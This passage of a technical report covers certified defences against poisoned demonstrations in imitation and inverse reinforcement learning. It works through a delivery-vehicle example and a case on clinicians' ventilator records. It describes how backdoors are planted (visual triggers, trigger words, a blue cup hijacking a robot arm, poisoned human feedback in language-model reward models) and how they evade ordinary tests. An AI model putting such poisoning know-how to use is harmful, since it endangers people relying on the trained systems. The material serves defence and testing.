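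Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes over several recent steps. In their worked example, six policies split three to three at a critical moment, so changing one policy could reverse the action. The same policies had voted 36 to 6 over the last seven steps, and if those votes were counted, changing two policies would not reverse the action. Counting votes over several steps helped in Freeway. In Highway, counting them over four steps lowered the average score from 29.1 to 13.4, because the car could not change its action quickly enough. A delivery vehicle would have the same problem when a child ran into the road, since votes from a moment earlier, when the road was clear, would still count.

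### From one action to a whole run

A certificate for one action leaves a gap. The company might certify that the vehicle brakes at a crowded crossing, while manipulated data have already led it to choose the crowded street. COPA therefore also computes a minimum for the total reward of a run:

1. Run the voting policy and record its total reward.
2. For a given number of changes, find every action that an attacker could force in each state along the way.
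3. Follow each of those actions to the state it leads to, and repeat the calculation there.
4. Take the lowest total reward on any branch.

The search requires each action to have one fixed outcome, but a certificate for a single action does not, because it concerns a state the system has already reached. Both require a choice among separate actions, such as "brake" and "drive on", so a continuous steering angle would first have to be divided into steps.

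The number of branches grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues limited these runs to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Pedestrians do not react the same way every time, which is a more basic reason why the search is impractical for the delivery company.

### Adding noise during training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions by using *differential privacy*. Organisations use this technique to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. It requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and for any possible result,

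probability of the result with D ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with D′ + δ

The number ε limits the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of a result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A small ε and δ therefore also limit how much any one person can manipulate the result by falsifying their data.

To protect whole trajectories, Liu and colleagues repeat these steps during training:

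1. Draw a random sample of trajectories.
2. For each one, work out how it would change the model's parameters, and shorten any change that exceeds a fixed length.
3. Average the changes and add random noise in proportion to that length.
4. Apply the noisy average to the model.

Suppose the total reward always lies between 0 and b, and the policy averages J when trained on the original data. After r changes to the data, it will still average at least

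e^(−ε)(J − bδ)

where ε and δ must now cover all r changes together. With J = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is 0.607 × 79 ≈ 47.9. If each changed trajectory adds 0.05 to ε, this covers ten changes. Twenty changes would raise ε to 1 and lower the minimum to 29.1 or less, since δ grows too.

Liu and colleagues report that, in Freeway, their method guarantees at least half the original performance with up to 7.17% of the trajectories changed, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate the improvement because COPA's dataset is much larger. In Liu and colleagues' dataset of 976 Freeway trajectories, 7.17% is about 70, while 0.008% of COPA's 121,892 is about 10. COPA's figure also applies to one short run, whereas theirs applies to the policy's average over full games.

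To compare the certificates for single actions more directly, the researchers chose a noise level at which the two methods scored about the same. Their method tolerated 58.7 changed trajectories per action in Freeway, against 10.1 for COPA. The gain in Breakout was much smaller, at 7.6 against 6.6. These results depend on a refinement called *Rényi differential privacy*, which bounds the total privacy loss over many training steps more tightly. With standard privacy accounting and the same noise, the method tolerated an average of only 0.7 changed trajectories in Freeway.

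More noise gives larger certificates but worse policies. In Breakout, the highest noise level reduced the average score from 385 to 268 with one learning algorithm and from 389 to 103 with another.

Liu and colleagues also attacked their own system. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous movements, they reversed the recorded rewards in 10% of the trajectories. The policy averaged 68.5, compared with a certified minimum of 48.8. When they reversed the rewards in 20%, it averaged 61.0, compared with a minimum of 23.2. The bound may be loose, or a better attack might have come closer to it. Demonstrations contain no recorded rewards, so someone attacking IRL would have to change something else.

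The method can protect individual steps instead of whole trajectories, which suits a threat model where the attacker edits stored files. For the same guaranteed reward, it tolerated about ten times as many changed steps as changed trajectories. In both versions, the guaranteed minimum applies to the average over the random noise in training, so a company that trains one policy and installs it in every vehicle could get one that falls below the minimum.

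### Giving each contributor one vote

COPA and the multi-level method were both built for offline reinforcement learning. A literature search found no certificate for IRL or imitation learning, but the search did not cover federated IRL or certificates for reward models. Research on the attacks is also recent, and *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* describes itself as the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that their feasibility test for reward poisoning also predicted which attacks would succeed in environments that are only approximately linear. That result could help a developer choose a resistant design, but it does not cover false demonstrations.

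The voting argument applies to IRL without a new proof, because it requires only that training on each part be repeatable and not depend on the other parts. The delivery company could fit a reward to each contributor's 50 runs, train a policy to maximise each reward, and let the 20 policies vote.

Suppose 15 policies vote to brake and five to drive on. Four manipulated contributors could change the result to 11 to 9 at worst, so the vehicle would still brake. A fifth could produce a tie, but the company can decide in advance that the vehicle brakes on a tie. It makes no difference how many runs each of the four supplied or how extreme those runs were.

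As with the robust averages, the company must group the runs by contributor. If it hashed each run separately, as COPA does, the two dishonest contributors' 100 runs would have an 89% chance of reaching all 20 parts. An attacker who reaches every part can in principle change every vote, so even a unanimous decision would have no certificate against these two people. An editor who alters files from all 20 contributors also reaches every part. The company also has to check identities, since one person with five accounts would have five votes.

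The contributors' earlier close-pass totals show how such a vote might go in the new district. Under rewards fitted to the seven honest contributors with no close passes, no time saving would justify one. For the six with one close pass in 50 runs, a close pass would have to save 20 minutes. It would have to save about 16 minutes for the four with two close passes and 12.5 minutes for the one with four. Under the two dishonest contributors' rewards, any time saving would justify a close pass.

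| Minutes saved by the short cut | Votes to decline | Votes to accept | Manipulated contributors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| 15 | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| 18 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| 25 | 7 | 13 | 2 |

In all four cases, the vote matches the true reward, under which a close pass is worthwhile only if it saves more than 20 minutes. In the last two cases, the certificate only just covers the two dishonest contributors in the threat model.

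Voting can also protect against backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out for image classifiers. Two dishonest contributors could train their own policies to respond to a sticker, but the other 18 policies would not learn that response. The protection fails if the sticker also causes errors in policies trained on honest data.

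### Adding noise to a reward

Differential privacy suits IRL unusually well because of its *post-processing* property, which means that any further calculation on a protected result keeps the same guarantee. If the company protects the inferred reward, it can train the policy as usual, as long as training doesn't use the demonstrations again. In maximum-entropy IRL where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the company only needs to protect the feature averages.

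For close passes, the company could cap each contributor's average at 0.1 per run, which no honest contributor exceeds. Any two contributors could then shift the average over all 20 by at most 0.01. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 0.02 gives ε = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 for the pair, with δ = 0. But that noise has a standard deviation of 0.028, more than the honest rate of 0.02 that the company wants to measure. With 2,000 contributors, two of them dishonest, the same ε would require a hundredth of the noise. Voting is therefore better for 20 contributors, while noise becomes practical with thousands. The other features would also need noise, and each would add to ε.

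The developer must also choose what to certify. Liu and colleagues measured J with the true reward, which an IRL developer does not have, but the bound applies to any quantity with known limits. If 98% of the vehicle's runs contain no close pass, ε = 0.5 guarantees that at least 0.607 × 98% ≈ 59% would still contain none after manipulation, which allows close passes in up to 41% of runs. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound, e^ε J + bδ. If the company applies it to the 2% of runs that contain a close pass, the guaranteed maximum is 1.65 × 2% ≈ 3.3%. For rare accidents, the developer should therefore certify the rate of harm directly, although this guarantee covers only the places and conditions in which the company measured the rate.

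### The accuracy lost to small parts

In the contributor vote, the honest drivers disagreed partly by chance, because each driver's 50 runs contained very few close passes. More runs per contributor would reduce this disagreement, as they do for the trimmed mean, and widen the vote margins.

The company could instead combine contributors into groups, but it would have fewer votes. With five groups of four people, a unanimous decision tolerates two dishonest contributors and a four-to-one decision tolerates only one. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest useful number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. A reward with three weights needs far fewer runs than a neural network that learns from camera images.

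Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that the same ratio limits every possible defence, so that if a classifier needs n clean examples to answer correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n false examples in a dataset of N. Their reasoning is that when N/n examples are false, a random draw of n contains one false example on average. They proved the conjecture in several special cases, including one where each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. It implies that voting is already close to the best possible defence, and that the way to tolerate more false data is to learn from fewer examples. Creating altered copies of the training images doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a set of traffic signs.

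If 50 runs are enough to learn the delivery company's reward, N/n is 20 runs, up to a constant factor. In every row of the table, the contributor vote tolerates 100 false runs from two people. This does not contradict the conjecture, which assumes that the attacker can place false examples anywhere in the data and does not account for the company knowing who supplied each run.

Levine and Feizi's defense lost much less accuracy when only the labels could be false. All the classifiers then shared features learned from the full set of images, and each used the labels in its own part. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90% instead of 56%, and the typical certificate covered 124 changed labels. A developer of a neural-network reward could learn the image features once and fit only the last step separately for each contributor. The features would have to come from trusted recordings, because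 contributors can affect what their cameras record by choosing where to drive.

Splitting the data doesn't have to slow training. Wang and Feizi shrank each network in proportion and trained 16 of them in 2.9 hours, while one large network took 5.3 hours. But the 16 networks took up to eight times as long as the large one to classify 50,000 images, and a vehicle has little time to wait for the networks to vote.

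A vote can also have a wide margin when most of the voting policies lack relevant evidence. In the earlier example, only three contributors drove at night, so the other 17 policies would have to guess how to treat night crossings. They might all guess the same way, and the resulting vote of 17 to 3 would tolerate six manipulated contributors even though none of the 17 contributors in the majority had driven at night. As with the median, the company should count only the contributors who recorded similar situations.

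### When the data may already be false

Wu and Liu and their colleagues define their certificates from a clean dataset and ask what would happen if someone then changed it. The delivery company has only its 1,000 stored runs, some of which may already be false.

For single actions, this makes no difference, because Levine and Feizi's theorem applies to any two datasets that differ by no more than the certified amount, whichever of them is clean. When the company's policies vote 17 to 3 against the short cut, the certificate covers six contributors. If no more than six are dishonest, the vehicle makes the same decision it would have made if they had all driven honestly.

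The company can compute the six from the votes alone, but the votes don't show whether two or eight contributors are dishonest. It has to set a limit on that number using its threat model and identity checks. Wu and colleagues add that their guarantee does not hold against someone who modifies the training algorithm, so the company must protect its code as carefully as its recordings.

A minimum for total reward is less useful when the data may be false. The company measures J on the policy it has trained, so if that policy came from manipulated data, J already includes the damage. The formula e^(−ε)(J − bδ) then gives a minimum for the policy that honest data would have produced, which nobody will install. A bound on the rate of harm can still show how much of the observed harm might be due to manipulation. If the average close-pass rate over repeated trainings is 3.3% and ε is 0.5 for two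 contributors, honest data would have given a rate of at least 2%. If 2% is still too high, removing the two contributors' data cannot make the vehicle safe enough.

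## Testing for hidden faults before release and limiting harm in use

Counting the trained delivery vehicle's close passes during test drives would expose a vehicle that drives badly everywhere, but would probably miss a backdoor, because an attacker has good reason to choose an unusual trigger. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, explains in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would become suspicious.

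### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* tested behaviour cloning in Car Racing, a simulated driving game in which the policy receives a small image of the track and outputs one of five actions. The researchers added a small red square to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated (2.31% of the dataset) and left every recorded action unchanged. The resulting policy scored 839 on average, compared with 841 for a policy cloned from unmarked data. When the square appeared, the poisoned policy accelerated about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the clean policy.

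A tester who happened to include the square might still have missed the fault, because showing it at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. Showing it when the policy was confident of some other action lowered the score to about −4,700.

In Bühler and Schutera's Lego experiment, adding three false episodes to 320 honest ones cut the success rate to zero when the trigger word was present and left it near 50% otherwise. Adding one false episode cut the rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. The fair baseline for both results is 27.8%, the rate with the trigger word for the model trained only on honest data, because the unfamiliar word alone lowered that model's success rate. The rate without the trigger word was measured in 30 trials per model, so a drop of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

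A backdoor can also redirect a robot to a different task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on four tasks, using 200 honest and two false demonstrations for each. When a blue cup was on the table, the arm carried out the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for a model trained only on honest data.

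These attackers also controlled the training procedure, which a contributor could not. In the same researchers' simulations, two older attacks that relied on ordinary training made the robot complete the attacker's task in only 13% and 15% of trials on average, but made it fail the instructed task in 70% to 94%, depending on the model. A contributor may therefore find it much easier to make a robot fail than to make it do something specific.

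Shared datasets give strangers an opportunity to add false demonstrations. *BAFFLE* (2022) raised this concern for offline reinforcement learning, where a developer might download a dataset, test the trained agent in normal scenarios and release it without showing it the trigger for a hidden fault. Robotics projects now pool recordings from many labs and homes. Bühler and Schutera cite the community data for LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, which contained 481 datasets and about 22,900 episodes. One per cent of those episodes would be about 230, while three episodes would be 0.013%. Their experiment does not show whether an attacker would need closer to three false episodes or 230 at that scale.

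A company that starts from a network pretrained on shared data inherits any backdoor in that network. Limits on the company's own contributors do not protect against such a backdoor, so the threat model should list the pretrained network as a separate source of risk.

### Whether an inferred reward would learn a trigger

All of these systems learned actions from demonstrations or policies from recorded rewards. None inferred a reward, so the results do not directly show that IRL would learn a trigger.

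The delivery vehicle's three features cannot represent a sticker. Suppose the company adds a fourth that counts close passes made while a sticker is in view, and three manipulated runs include both the sticker and a close pass. No honest run includes the sticker, so the other 997 runs provide no evidence about this feature, and maximum-entropy IRL would raise its weight without limit. The company could keep the weight finite by adding two imaginary runs with the sticker, one with a close pass and one without. The odds of a close pass in front of a sticker would then be 4 to 1, and the usual penalty of 3.9 would become a bonus of about 1.4.

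A neural-network reward has no separate weight for stickers, so honest runs on similar streets would partly counteract the false ones. But if a mark always accompanies an action, the network can fit the demonstrations better by using the mark, as a cloned policy can.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *adversarial imitation*, in which a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its output serves as the learner's reward. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found that discriminators tend to pick up accidental links between visual details and the expert's recordings, and then give a poor reward. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues used with the simulated ant, also trains a discriminator, so it could plausibly have the same fault.

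Rewards learned from people's preferences have a similar weakness. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features could distort the reward. Policies trained on a distorted reward scored highly on it but poorly on the true reward. These faults were accidental, but two 2023 papers on language models, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* and *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, describe reward models that learned deliberately planted triggers.

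A trigger in the reward can do harm only if it affects the policy. If the sticker never appears in the simulator, a vehicle that learns its policy there gets no practice responding to it, but a vehicle that uses the reward to plan while driving could respond the first time it saw one. Language-model experiments also suggest that the second stage matters. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained by direct preference optimisation on data with 10% false comparisons came to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those comparisons, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted behaviour if the trigger appears often enough during training.

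The simulator could also be a source of backdoors. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a simulated car that waited properly for another vehicle at a junction. After training in a tampered simulator with unchanged rewards, the car began to stop but drove on when the trigger appeared, and crashed. The company therefore has to test both the reward and the policy, and protect the simulator as well as the recordings.

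### Inspecting the reward on known hazards

The company can evaluate a reward in situations that no test drive would reach. For each hazard on its list, it should write down a safe run and an unsafe run from the same starting point, calculate both returns under the inferred reward, and check that the safe run scores higher. The crowded short cut would fail this check, because the inferred reward scores taking it 1.5 points higher than declining it. A reward with a weight of 40 on completed trips would fail on a delivery that the vehicle can complete only by passing close to a pedestrian.

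The same comparison can test a suspected trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies it to language reward models by scoring the same two answers with and without the trigger and checking whether the preferred answer changes. The check is quick, but it only tests triggers that someone has already suggested.

Trusted people can also rank a set of trajectories, and the company can use the *trajectory alignment coefficient* to measure how closely the reward's ranking agrees with theirs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) recommends this measure because it doesn't require the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to evaluate learned rewards without training a policy. A reward with a high overall score can still contain a dangerous error. Twenty trajectories form 190 pairs, so a reward that ranks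 squeezing past a child above waiting, but gets every other pair right, still ranks 99.5% of the pairs correctly. The company should therefore check every hazard pair separately.

Good behaviour in a test drive can't replace these checks, and it may not carry over to a newly trained policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested adversarial IRL in a simulated maze. Policies trained alongside the learned reward scored between −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as training on the true reward (−5.2). Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored between −31 and −27. The company should therefore also test a newly trained policy, even if it plans to release the one that learned alongside the reward.

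### Measuring the distance between rewards

The company can also fit a separate reward to each contributor's runs and look for rewards that differ from the rest, but comparing the raw weights would be misleading. Doubling the true weights is harmless but moves them 22.4 units by Euclidean distance, while the weights that make the vehicle take the short cut are only 6.5 units from the true ones. With richer rewards, shaping can also change the raw numbers without changing the best policy.

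EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, removes both of these irrelevant differences:

1. Choose a collection of *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Replace each reward with a standard version that cancels any shaping:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the average is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A.
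3. Calculate the correlation r between the two standardised rewards over the collection. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change r.
4. The distance is √((1 − r)/2). It is 0 when the standardised rewards agree perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that when two rewards are a small distance apart, policies optimal for one can lose only a limited amount under the other, even in a new environment, provided that the collection covers the transitions these policies make. Their deliberately faulty "Mirage" reward shows why this coverage matters. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, which it rewards more than the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward that worked well and one from adversarial IRL.

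| Reward | Distance from true reward, random movement | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixture of both | Average return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward based on states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When tested only on random movement or only on expert runs, Mirage looks better than the reward that worked. Only the mixture of the two includes enough visits to the faulty spot to reveal the fault.

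A simpler version of the calculation shows the same problem in the delivery data. The company's reward contains no shaping, so the company can correlate the returns of whole runs. Suppose it compares the true reward, which gives completed trips a weight of 10, with the misleading one, which gives them a weight of 40. If every run in the collection completes its trip, the correlation between the two rewards' returns is 1 and the distance is zero. Now suppose the company stages a collection in which half the runs are completed, half include a close pass, and times have a standard deviation of one minute, with all three varying independently. The correlation falls to 0.80 and the distance rises to 0.32.

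*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances between reward functions that also account for how the environment responds. One version subtracts the value of the current state from each reward, adds the discounted value of the next state and averages over what might happen next. It then scales the results to a common size before comparing them. A small STARC distance guarantees that following the wrong reward causes little loss in performance. A large one guarantees that the loss will be large in some cases, which EPIC does not guarantee.

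In small random environments, STARC distances correlated more strongly with the actual loss (0.856) than EPIC distances did (0.778). Estimates are less reliable with continuous movements. On a simulated robot arm, sampling noise produced a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was zero. The estimates still ranked the two pairs tested correctly, as they put exactly opposite rewards 1.71 apart.

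*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these distances as particularly suitable when the true reward is available, but the delivery company can only compare contributors with one another. Few of their runs include close passes. Suppose the company instead uses a collection in which half the runs include a close pass and journey times vary independently, with a standard deviation of ten minutes. A reward that accepts a close pass to save 20 minutes is then at a distance of 0.38 from the rewards of the two dishonest contributors, which attach no penalty to close passes. It is equally far from the rewards of the seven honest contributors who made no close passes, because their fitted penalties have no limit.

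The distance measures how much two rewards differ, but not which is more dangerous. The company could fit each reward to several contributors' runs to reduce noise, then examine the hazards on which the groups' rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable when the sources are independent, but an attacker with enough accounts could create the largest cluster.

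### Searching for an unknown trigger

When nobody knows what the trigger might be, a computer can search for one in a simulator. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries different sequences of actions by another agent, focuses on those that make the tested policy do badly, and replays the worst to confirm that they reliably cause the failure. The search doesn't need access to the policy's parameters or training data. In a contest between simulated humanoid robots trained by reinforcement learning, it found over 99% of the backdoors.

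Their method detects a trigger by the drop in return. In IRL, a manipulated reward might give the triggered behaviour a high score, so a developer should measure harm directly, for example by counting close passes. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *BehaviorGuard* that even in ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active.

The simulator must also be able to produce the trigger. A search that varies only the movements of other vehicles will not find a trigger that is a sticker. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes triggers made of natural conditions that rarely occur together, which are harder to find because no single part looks out of place. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, a parked van and a pedestrian in a red coat, can combine in more than a million ways.

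Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. Resilience Media (2026), reporting on the US research programme TrojAI, describes "natural Trojans" that arise by accident, such as when an image classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them. The company has to fix these too, since an attacker could exploit them. The same report says that detection methods rarely transfer well between different kinds of AI system, so a detector's success with images or language is weak evidence that it will work on a driving reward.

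### Planting false demonstrations

The company can test its defences by planting demonstrations it knows to be false. TrojAI provides a precedent, as IARPA, which runs the programme, had research teams develop their detectors on specially designed datasets and then analysed the conditions under which each one worked. For demonstrations, a test could go as follows:

1. Testers from outside the data team produce false runs of every kind in the threat model, including edited files and runs with triggers.
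2. They add one attack to a copy of the dataset, at a share the threat model allows, without telling the reviewers where it is.
3. The company applies all its usual screening and training to the copy.
4. The testers record which stage, if any, caught the attack. If nothing caught it, they measure how far the reward's trade-offs moved and what the vehicle then did.
5. They repeat the test with other attacks, then delete the copies.

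The fourth step matters because an attack that gets past every screen can still fail. A robust average, for example, might make some false runs harmless.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the company catches 18 of 20 planted attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. If it catches all 20, the rate could still be as high as 14%. It would have to catch all 59 of 59 to show that it misses fewer than 5%. Fifty runs that follow the same plan count as one attack, since a screen that misses one will probably miss the rest.

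Repeating the test 59 times is easy with a three-weight reward but takes a lot of computation with a large network. In that case, the company could run most tests on the screening stage alone and only a few through full training. The results apply only to attacks like the ones the testers planted, so someone who knows the defences well should design some of those attacks.

### What 30,000 successful trials can prove

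Suppose the finished vehicle completes 30,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. A single failure would raise this upper limit to about 1 in 6,300.

At five minutes each, the trials would take 2,500 hours of driving. The result may still not be good enough, because a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could have one dangerous failure every day and remain within the limit.

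The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the vehicle's future use. Thirty thousand simulated trials based on 100 street scenes provide much less evidence about new streets than 30,000 independent trials would. If a sticker appears in one trial in a million, there is a 97% chance that none of the 30,000 trials will include it, so the vehicle could pass even if it fails every time the sticker appears. After release, the attacker decides how often the sticker appears, so its frequency during testing gives no useful limit on future harm.

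Dividing the trials among known hazards gives more relevant but weaker limits on the failure rate. With 1,000 successful trials for each of 30 hazards, the company can say, again at 95% confidence, that the failure rate for any one hazard is at most about 1 in 330. Hazards missing from the list remain untested. A certificate can cover manipulations that nobody tried, but only for the decisions the company chose to certify.

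### Limits that do not depend on the reward

Some faults will pass every test, so the company also needs limits that hold even when the inferred reward is wrong. The simplest are fixed constraints, such as a maximum speed or a ban on entering certain streets at busy times. A rule that closes the crowded short cut works no matter how much weight the reward gives to saving time, but it does not protect people on a dangerous street that nobody thought to close.

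A *safety filter* checks each action just before the vehicle carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop. Allowing half a second for the system to react adds 2.5 metres, so the filter should start braking when a pedestrian in the vehicle's path is 8.75 metres away. This rule does not depend on the reward, so a sticker that alters the reward cannot change it. However, the filter fails if the sensors miss the pedestrian, and a contributor who can corrupt the reward's image network might also corrupt the network that detects people. The filter should therefore use separately trained software and, ideally, a different sensor, such as radar.

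A filter also has to leave the vehicle usable. If it brakes for everyone on a busy pavement, the vehicle will hardly move, so the company will probably restrict the filter to people directly ahead. It will then miss some close passes, as well as harms that its rule doesn't cover, such as blocking an ambulance.

Some protective layers are not safety filters in this sense. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines an imitation policy with a lower-level controller that keeps the system close to its intended behaviour despite disturbances and model errors. The controller would help a delivery vehicle cope with wind or worn brakes, but if manipulated demonstrations had corrupted the policy, it would help the vehicle carry out the wrong behaviour more accurately.

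A monitor can look for unusual decisions while the system operates. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues compare each action's probability with its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. They found that backdoored policies deviate from normal even without the trigger, so a monitor might raise an alarm before an attack. Their threshold would flag about 5% of clean runs by design, and the company would first need clean runs for comparison.

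The automatic response to repeated alarms would be unsafe on a street because it can replace the policy's action with the one usually taken at the same time step in clean runs, without checking that the situations match. A delivery vehicle should instead slow down and stop somewhere safe.

Human takeover suits problems that develop slowly, such as a vehicle stuck behind roadworks, but it is a poor defence against sudden failures. If a remote operator needs three seconds to understand the situation and react, a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time. An attacker could also activate the same backdoor across a fleet, and one operator can't take over 20 vehicles at once. Each vehicle must therefore be able to stop without waiting for a person.

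The company can limit early harm by releasing a few vehicles first. Ten vehicles making 20 runs a day would complete 6,000 runs in a month. A fault that occurs independently in one run in 1,000 would have a 99.8% chance of appearing in that time. A backdoor would not appear if the attacker waited for the full release to trigger it. The company should therefore continue monitoring after the first month and keep the ability to stop the whole fleet.

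If a serious fault appears, the company can quickly return the vehicles to an earlier version, which is called *rollback*. But the earlier version may contain the same backdoor if the company trained it on the same contributors' data. The company should keep a fallback trained only on the trusted set, even if it drives more slowly or serves fewer streets, and test it regularly, since roads change.

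Further training on clean data may not remove the fault. After Huang and colleagues gave a backdoored simulated robot 5,000 more training steps on clean demonstrations, the attacker's task still succeeded in 73% of triggered trials, down from 86%. Normal success also fell, from 95% to 90%, so some of the drop may reflect a less capable robot. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) identifies a related problem in language-model agents. Later reinforcement learning that rewards only task completion does not penalise a hidden behaviour that still lets the agent finish the task.

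The company should therefore start again from a model that predates the suspect data. Influence functions can help trace which demonstrations contributed to the fault. The company should remove these, along with any runs that the affected vehicles recorded, and infer the reward again before training a policy. If it retrained only the policy, the new policy would learn the same fault from the old reward. Even this will fail if the company has missed any false demonstrations, so the new vehicle has to pass the same tests and begin with another limited release.

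## Applying the defences in medicine and driving

The delivery company can meet its contributors, stage dangerous situations and stop its whole fleet. Developers who use IRL on real data usually lack at least one of these advantages. For example, hospital records come from staff who were treating patients and didn't intend to demonstrate anything. A navigation service collects trips from millions of strangers.

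### Rewards inferred from clinicians' records

Medical researchers have used IRL mainly in intensive care. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) looks for the reward behind clinicians' use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2022 review, *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, two of which used IRL. All six relied on US hospital data, mostly from a single centre. Researchers still train and score IRL policies on stored records, and clinicians do not use them to treat patients.

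Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when to take patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol to give them. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a research database of patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. From 8,860 adult admissions with invasive ventilation, they excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or were not successfully discharged. They then used 707 admissions in which the patient received propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing.

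Each state consisted of 13 features, including heart rate, oxygen settings, age and weight. Staff measure some of these several times an hour and others only every few hours, so the researchers fitted curves to the measurements and read off a value for every ten minutes. An action combined the ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four propofol levels. The reward had seven terms, based on guidelines from a different hospital, and the researchers used IRL only to find the weight of each term.

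The researchers first tried Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature expectations, but it did not converge. They attributed this to features that depend on how long a patient stays and how often staff insert the breathing tube. Crowded wards and personal preferences also affect both. The robust averages described earlier rely on the same kind of matching, so a developer would first need features that are comparable across short and long stays, such as rates per day.

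Yu and colleagues then used Bayesian IRL, which gave these weights:

| What the term scores | Inferred weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sharp changes in those signs (penalty) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Being off it with oxygen measures outside the guidelines (penalty) | 0.08 | 0.14 |
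| Each further period on it | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Putting the patient on it, or back on it (penalty) | 0.02 | 0.14 |

They checked the result by comparing the new policy's choices with the clinicians' in the test admissions. The choices matched on 53.9% of combined actions. A policy trained with seven equal weights matched the clinicians on 53.5%, although its penalty for putting a patient back on the ventilator was seven times as heavy. If someone had altered the records enough to turn one set of weights into the other, the match rate would have changed by less than half a percentage point.

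Agreement with staff on the ventilator alone was 99.7%, but a rule of always leaving the ventilator as it was could score slightly higher. The test data average about 1,065 ten-minute steps per admission. If staff switched the ventilator on once and off once in that time, the rule would agree with them in 99.8% of steps.

The policy also matched 63.4% of the clinicians' sedative doses for patients who needed the breathing tube more than once, compared with 44.5% for patients who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt. A reward that fits unsuccessful treatment better than successful treatment is a poor basis for new protocols, even if nobody has manipulated the records.

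Anyone reusing the weights would also need to check the code. The paper describes the term with the largest weight as a penalty for time on the ventilator, but its printed formula adds the term instead of subtracting it, which would reward keeping patients on the ventilator.

### Why ordinary practice can look like manipulation

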